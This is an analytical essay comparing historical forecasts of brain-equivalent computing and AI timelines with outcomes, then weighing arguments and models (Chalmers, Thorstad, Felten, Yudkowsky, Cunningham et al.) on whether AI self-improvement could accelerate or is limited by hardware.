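The philosopher Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 10^14 as a lower bound. For an upper bound, he counted the signals passing through synapses, the connections between neurons:

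10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17.

He rounded this to 10^17 operations per second. The fastest computer of December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12, and he assumed that speeds would double every 12 to 18 months. That put the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. (The later pair of dates fits the unrounded figure, which was about 17 doublings away.)

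Kurzweil made a similar estimate in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), assuming 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second at each connection. He got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for the brain, and expected supercomputers to reach this by about 2010 and a $1,000 computer by about 2020.

The table shows when the fastest listed machine passed each figure and gives an example of what AI could do at the time.

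| Estimate | Operations per second | Expected date | Machine that passed it | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec; Bostrom, lower bound | 10^14 | 2004–2008 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | A driverless car completed a 212-kilometre desert course |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | About 2010 | Tianhe-2, 2013 | Neural networks had recently taken the lead in labelling photographs |
| Bostrom, upper bound | 10^17 | 2015–2024 | Summit, 2018 | Programs had beaten the best Go players, and OpenAI released its first GPT model |

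Moravec's forecast for cheap machines also came close. In 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a $1,999 graphics card that it rates at about 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second. That is slightly more than 10^14, for about $1,000 in 1998 prices, although a card is not a complete computer and its operations are less flexible than a general-purpose processor's instructions. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy roughly 190 times as much computing power by 2020.

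### What the missed dates show

In an October 2005 postscript to his paper, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, more than Moravec's figure for the brain, but that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. By 2018 the fastest machine had passed Bostrom's upper bound too. Reaching the brain's estimated speed was not sufficient for human-level AI.

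Hardware may still have been important. Bostrom had said that AI researchers might need up to another decade to get access to such machines. His forecast also required a breakthrough in software, and he made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough by about 2012. In 2005, a laboratory with a fast enough computer had no suitable program to run on it.

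The estimates also measure only how fast a brain runs, but a neural network first needs an enormous amount of computing to learn. Even at full speed, Blue Gene/L would have needed 37 years to train GPT-3 and about 61,000 years to train Grok 4. So hardware still severely limited language models in 2005, when, according to the forecasts, it had caught up with the brain.

### Carlsmith and Cotra

In 2020 two researchers at the foundation Open Philanthropy studied how much computation it takes to run something like a brain and how much it takes to train it. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked on the first question, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that it takes more than 10^21. Several of his estimates fell between 10^13 and 10^17.

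One of Carlsmith's methods starts from the brain's energy use. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

If every operation involves erasing at least one bit, this is also a ceiling on operations per second.

The answer would be different for a faithful copy of the brain's biology. Bostrom reported in 2005 that simulating a whole brain at the level of detail planned by the Blue Brain project, a Swiss-American effort to model brain tissue, would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, nine times LineShine's speed. Carlsmith was asking about the brain's abilities, which may need much less computing power.

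At 16-bit precision, one H100 does about 10^15 operations per second, which Carlsmith thinks is "more likely than not" enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. If he is right, the AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks already have enough processing speed for millions of brains, and the missing parts are the software and the training.

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" were guesses at the computing needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One anchor was the computing a person's brain does while they grow up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for about a billion seconds, or 32 years, this comes to 10^24 FLOP. Another was all the computing that animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution, which she put at about 10^41 FLOP.

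Cotra gave most weight to the estimates in between. These assumed a neural network that does about as much computing per second as a brain, and extrapolated from existing networks to find how much training it would need. The result depends heavily on how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well. A word prediction can be checked at once, while decisions about running a company may take years to judge. She combined her estimates with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and better methods, and put the median date at about 2050.

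Google's language model PaLM passed the lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP in 2022, and Grok 4 used about 500 times that amount, but no new Industrial Revolution has followed. This is only weak evidence against Cotra's method, since she had given that anchor a weight of 5%.

Her lowest and highest anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude, but exponential growth turns large uncertainties about computing into smaller ones about time. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will cross the whole range in 24 years. If better methods also make each operation three times as productive every year, it will take less than 15. The date depends heavily on whether such growth continues, and much of the recent growth in training compute came from higher spending, which can't keep rising this fast forever.

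In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040, partly because she now thought that automating AI research could be enough to set off the larger change. In a 2023 discussion she expected AI to be able to do more than 99% of fully remote jobs in about 13 years. Her original model assumed that better methods would halve the computing needed for a fixed result every two to three years. The later estimate of a threefold gain each year means a halving every seven or eight months, so at least one of her inputs was probably too cautious.

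### Forecasts of capability

Forecasts of what machines will be able to do have been less accurate than forecasts of their speed, though many are not yet due. The table includes several that Chalmers collected in *The Singularity* (2010). "Singularity" here means a period when machine intelligence grows far beyond the human level.

| Forecast | Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000 | Wrong |
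| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity by 2021 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2030 | Open |
| Bostrom, 2008 | Less than a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2033 | Open |
| Chalmers, 2010 | No human-level AI expected within 30 years | Open |
| Cotra, 2020 | Even odds of transformative AI by about 2050 | Open |

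Yudkowsky's date came from extending hardware trends, and he later marked the essay as obsolete. Good's was also decades too early.

The AI systems of 2026 make Kurzweil's date look much less far-fetched than it did in 2010, but they don't settle whether it is right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a test by Anthropic in which its model Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time. But models failed at METR's task of designing useful new evaluations. A system can be better than people at one part of research and much worse at another, so "human-level AI" may not have a clear arrival date.

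Chalmers thought hardware growth was a poor guide to AI progress because the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and nobody had come close. That was a reasonable description of the field in 2010. But the transformer, introduced in 2017, owes much of its advantage to scale, so hardware growth also affected which algorithm turned out to be the right one.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

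Most hardware forecasts assume that people will keep doing the research. *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a blog post, quotes Yudkowsky's recollection of asking Kurzweil about a graph of how much computing power $1,000 would buy. The graph showed computers equal to a human brain, then a thousand times as powerful, then a billion times, all on the same trend line. Machines that powerful might speed up the development of their successors, and the old trend would then no longer apply.

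Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

There is a simpler version that uses only speed. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on. The total is

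2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. Chalmers treats this "speed explosion" as separate from an intelligence explosion, because a faster machine need not be a cleverer one. Recent hardware history isn't encouraging for it, since most new computing power comes from parallel work and not from faster clocks. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, adds that new hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, which fast-thinking designers can't speed up by a factor of thousands overnight.

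For the intelligence explosion, Chalmers identifies the crucial assumption as a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a hundredfold in about 48 generations. But suppose the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. The total is then

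1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21,

so the whole endless series of machines ends up only 21% more intelligent than the machine that started it.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious objection of this kind, but thinks the thesis has some plausibility. His main example is Alan Turing. He says a fairly small gap in ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

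Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement, when the easy discoveries are gone. He also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers is therefore using an example of design talent to support a claim about intelligence.

### Thorstad's 33-million-fold increase

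Thorstad begins his argument against a link between hardware and intelligence with transistor counts. The leading chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. He thinks many people will find this implausible. He says anyone who accepts it has to explain what kind of intelligence grew that much and why more of it should bring a proportionate increase in design ability.

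This is a good objection to the popular inference from computing power to intelligence, but it doesn't directly test Chalmers's thesis, which concerns what happens once computers can design their successors. Computers could not do this for most of those 50 years, and transistor counts do not measure design ability.

Thorstad also concludes that if intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power, it can grow exponentially only if computing power grows faster than exponentially. That is true if intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing power, but not if it follows a power law. For example, if intelligence grew with the square root of the number of transistors, it would still have grown exponentially, doubling every four years instead of every two, and would have increased about 5,700-fold by 2022.

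His point about ideas getting harder to find is more damaging, because it applies to machine researchers as well as human ones. He cites an estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put vastly more money and people into the research. Machines could supply some of that extra effort, but they would be looking for discoveries that earlier researchers had missed or found too difficult.

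Thorstad also warns against assuming that fast growth will last. A 1960 model of world population fitted past data with a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Population growth has since slowed, and forecasters expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Felten's growth equation

On CITP Blog, Felten turned the steady rise of computer chess ratings into a model of self-improvement. Suppose that machine intelligence, *I*, improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

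d*I*/d*t* = log *I*.

Intelligence at time *T* then grows roughly as *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than linearly. Each machine is better at design than the last, but by so little that progress hardly accelerates.

The table compares this with three other rules. In each case intelligence starts at 10 and initially grows by one unit a year.

| Rate of improvement grows with | After 9 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
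|---|---|---|---|
| The logarithm of intelligence | 20.5 | 90 | 197 |
| The square root of intelligence | 21.0 | 123 | 360 |
| Intelligence | 24.6 | 1,480 | 220,000 |
| The square of intelligence | 100 | Infinite after 10 years | – |

Three of the four rules give similar results for the first nine years, so a decade of measurements with ordinary errors might not show whether future progress will be slow or exponential. The fourth rule leads to hyperbolic growth. Thorstad notes that Bostrom used a model of this type in 2014, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

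Felten finds it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, but says nobody can be sure. His result also depends on the unit he uses, just as the chess result depended on whether skill was measured in Elo or ExpElo. The same machines would improve faster than exponentially if measured by *e* raised to the power of *I*. Chalmers, arguing the other side, concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails.

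Chalmers tries to avoid the problem by making his argument without relying on the concept of intelligence. He says the argument requires only some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and that improves other important abilities as it grows. Programming is easier to observe than general intelligence, but he calls it an open question whether better programs would also be better at science or diplomacy.

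### Many copies

Felten's equation describes one intelligence improving itself, but a company can run many copies of an AI researcher at once. A new human researcher needs years of education, but Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that if one AI became skilled in some field, others could load its program and immediately be just as good.

Hardware growth matters directly here, because twice as many chips can run twice as many copies. Cunningham and colleagues model the effective number of AI researchers as

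*N* = *K* × *C*^γ,

where *K* is the computing used to run them, *C* is their capability and γ is the value of capability compared with numbers. Using an older study, they put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3 when *C* is *e* raised to the power of the ECI score. One extra ECI point is then worth as much as 16% to 35% more copies. They also cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If AI researchers get a constant share of those chips, the growth in copies alone is worth four to eight ECI points a year.

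This may overstate the benefit, because AI research consists largely of experiments and the copies would have to share the computers that run them. A thousand more AI researchers with no more computing for experiments would mostly be waiting to run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development computing on experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model.

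### The feedback condition

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that the debate should be about returns on reinvestment, meaning how much more a machine can improve by using its gains to improve itself. He explained this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, a neutron splits a uranium atom and releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron is called *k*. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction keeps growing.

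The speed of growth in a feedback process depends on the length of each cycle as well as the strength of the feedback. In Fermi's reactor, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared with a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same growth per generation on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, a cycle that requires a new chip factory takes years, while one that only changes software could be much shorter.

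Yudkowsky uses the reactor to introduce the question, not as evidence that AI will behave the same way. He describes three broad possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are logarithmic, so investing 1,000 units of work yields 6.908 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), and reinvesting that raises the return only to 6.915. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up economic growth. In an "intelligence explosion", returns are strong and fast enough for a machine to improve itself enormously in a short time.

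As evidence for the explosion, he points to human evolution, which did not need ten times as long for each comparable step in intelligence. He admits this is greatly oversimplified. Evolution also worked very differently from a company training a neural network, so the comparison is weak evidence about present-day AI.

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition in a form that researchers can try to measure. They define algorithmic efficiency, *A*, as the inverse of the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability. They then ask how much faster *A* would improve if it were 1% higher, with the same number of human researchers and the same computers. If the pace of improvement rose by more than 1%, each gain would speed up the next enough for the percentage growth rate to keep rising. If it rose by exactly 1%, growth would be exponential. If it rose by less, growth would continue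 at a falling percentage rate.

In Felten's model, a 1% rise in intelligence raises the pace of improvement by 1/ln *I* per cent, which falls below the 1% threshold once *I* passes 2.72 and keeps shrinking as *I* grows. Thorstad and Felten both give reasons to expect weak feedback, but neither measures how strong it is in AI research today.

### Does AI meet the condition today?

Cunningham and colleagues' provisional answer is no. They break the feedback into three factors, which must multiply to more than 1 for growth to accelerate by itself:

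- **The return on research.** Algorithmic efficiency and the total effort going into research have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this factor at 1.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much one more ECI point raises effective research effort, and there is hardly any direct evidence for it.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Epoch AI's data suggest that multiplying efficiency or training compute by 2.72 adds about 6.5 ECI points. (A tenfold increase adds about 15.)

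The unknown factor must therefore be more than

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15.

Each ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

This result does not depend on the unit of capability, which deals with one of the main objections to Chalmers and Felten. If Epoch AI doubled every number on its index, a 2.72-fold gain in efficiency would add 13 points instead of 6.5, but each point would contribute half as much to research, so the product of the two would be the same.

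To estimate the current value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The three factors then multiply to about 0.56, while the condition requires 1. To reach 1, the productivity gain over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

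The fourfold figure is a self-reported estimate that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point. Faster engineering also doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because research needs computing for experiments too.

But other inputs could give the opposite answer. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency as high as tenfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still only triples, the return on research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below their 9% estimate. Research effort may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had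 grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation shows what needs measuring, but it is too uncertain to settle whether AI has crossed the threshold.

It is also an average over a period when the effect seems to have been getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill say in a note published by METR (2026) that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

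Fast progress alone wouldn't show that the condition holds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "reproduction number", like the one for an epidemic, that is above 1 when improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. It concludes that progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and that the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. Larger budgets and more chips can produce rapid progress without this compounding. We therefore can't tell from a rising ECI score how much of the progress comes from AI improving itself.

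### Hardware as a limit on self-improvement

Even if the feedback became strong enough, it might not last. If AI makes one of two equally costly parts of training a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half, as with Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of research than others, so there may be "growth spurts" that end when the parts it helps less with become the bottleneck.

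Computing itself could be such a bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the progress in algorithms paid off only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases *C* from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* any further does nothing until *T* grows as well. In that world, AI researchers could invent superb algorithms overnight, and everyone would still have to wait for the hardware.

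AI progress may depend less strictly on hardware growth than this suggests. Developers may have found methods that suit large computers simply because their computers were getting larger, and they might find different methods if that growth stopped. But if the best methods always need more computing power, the pace of hardware growth will continue to limit AI progress even after machines take over the research.
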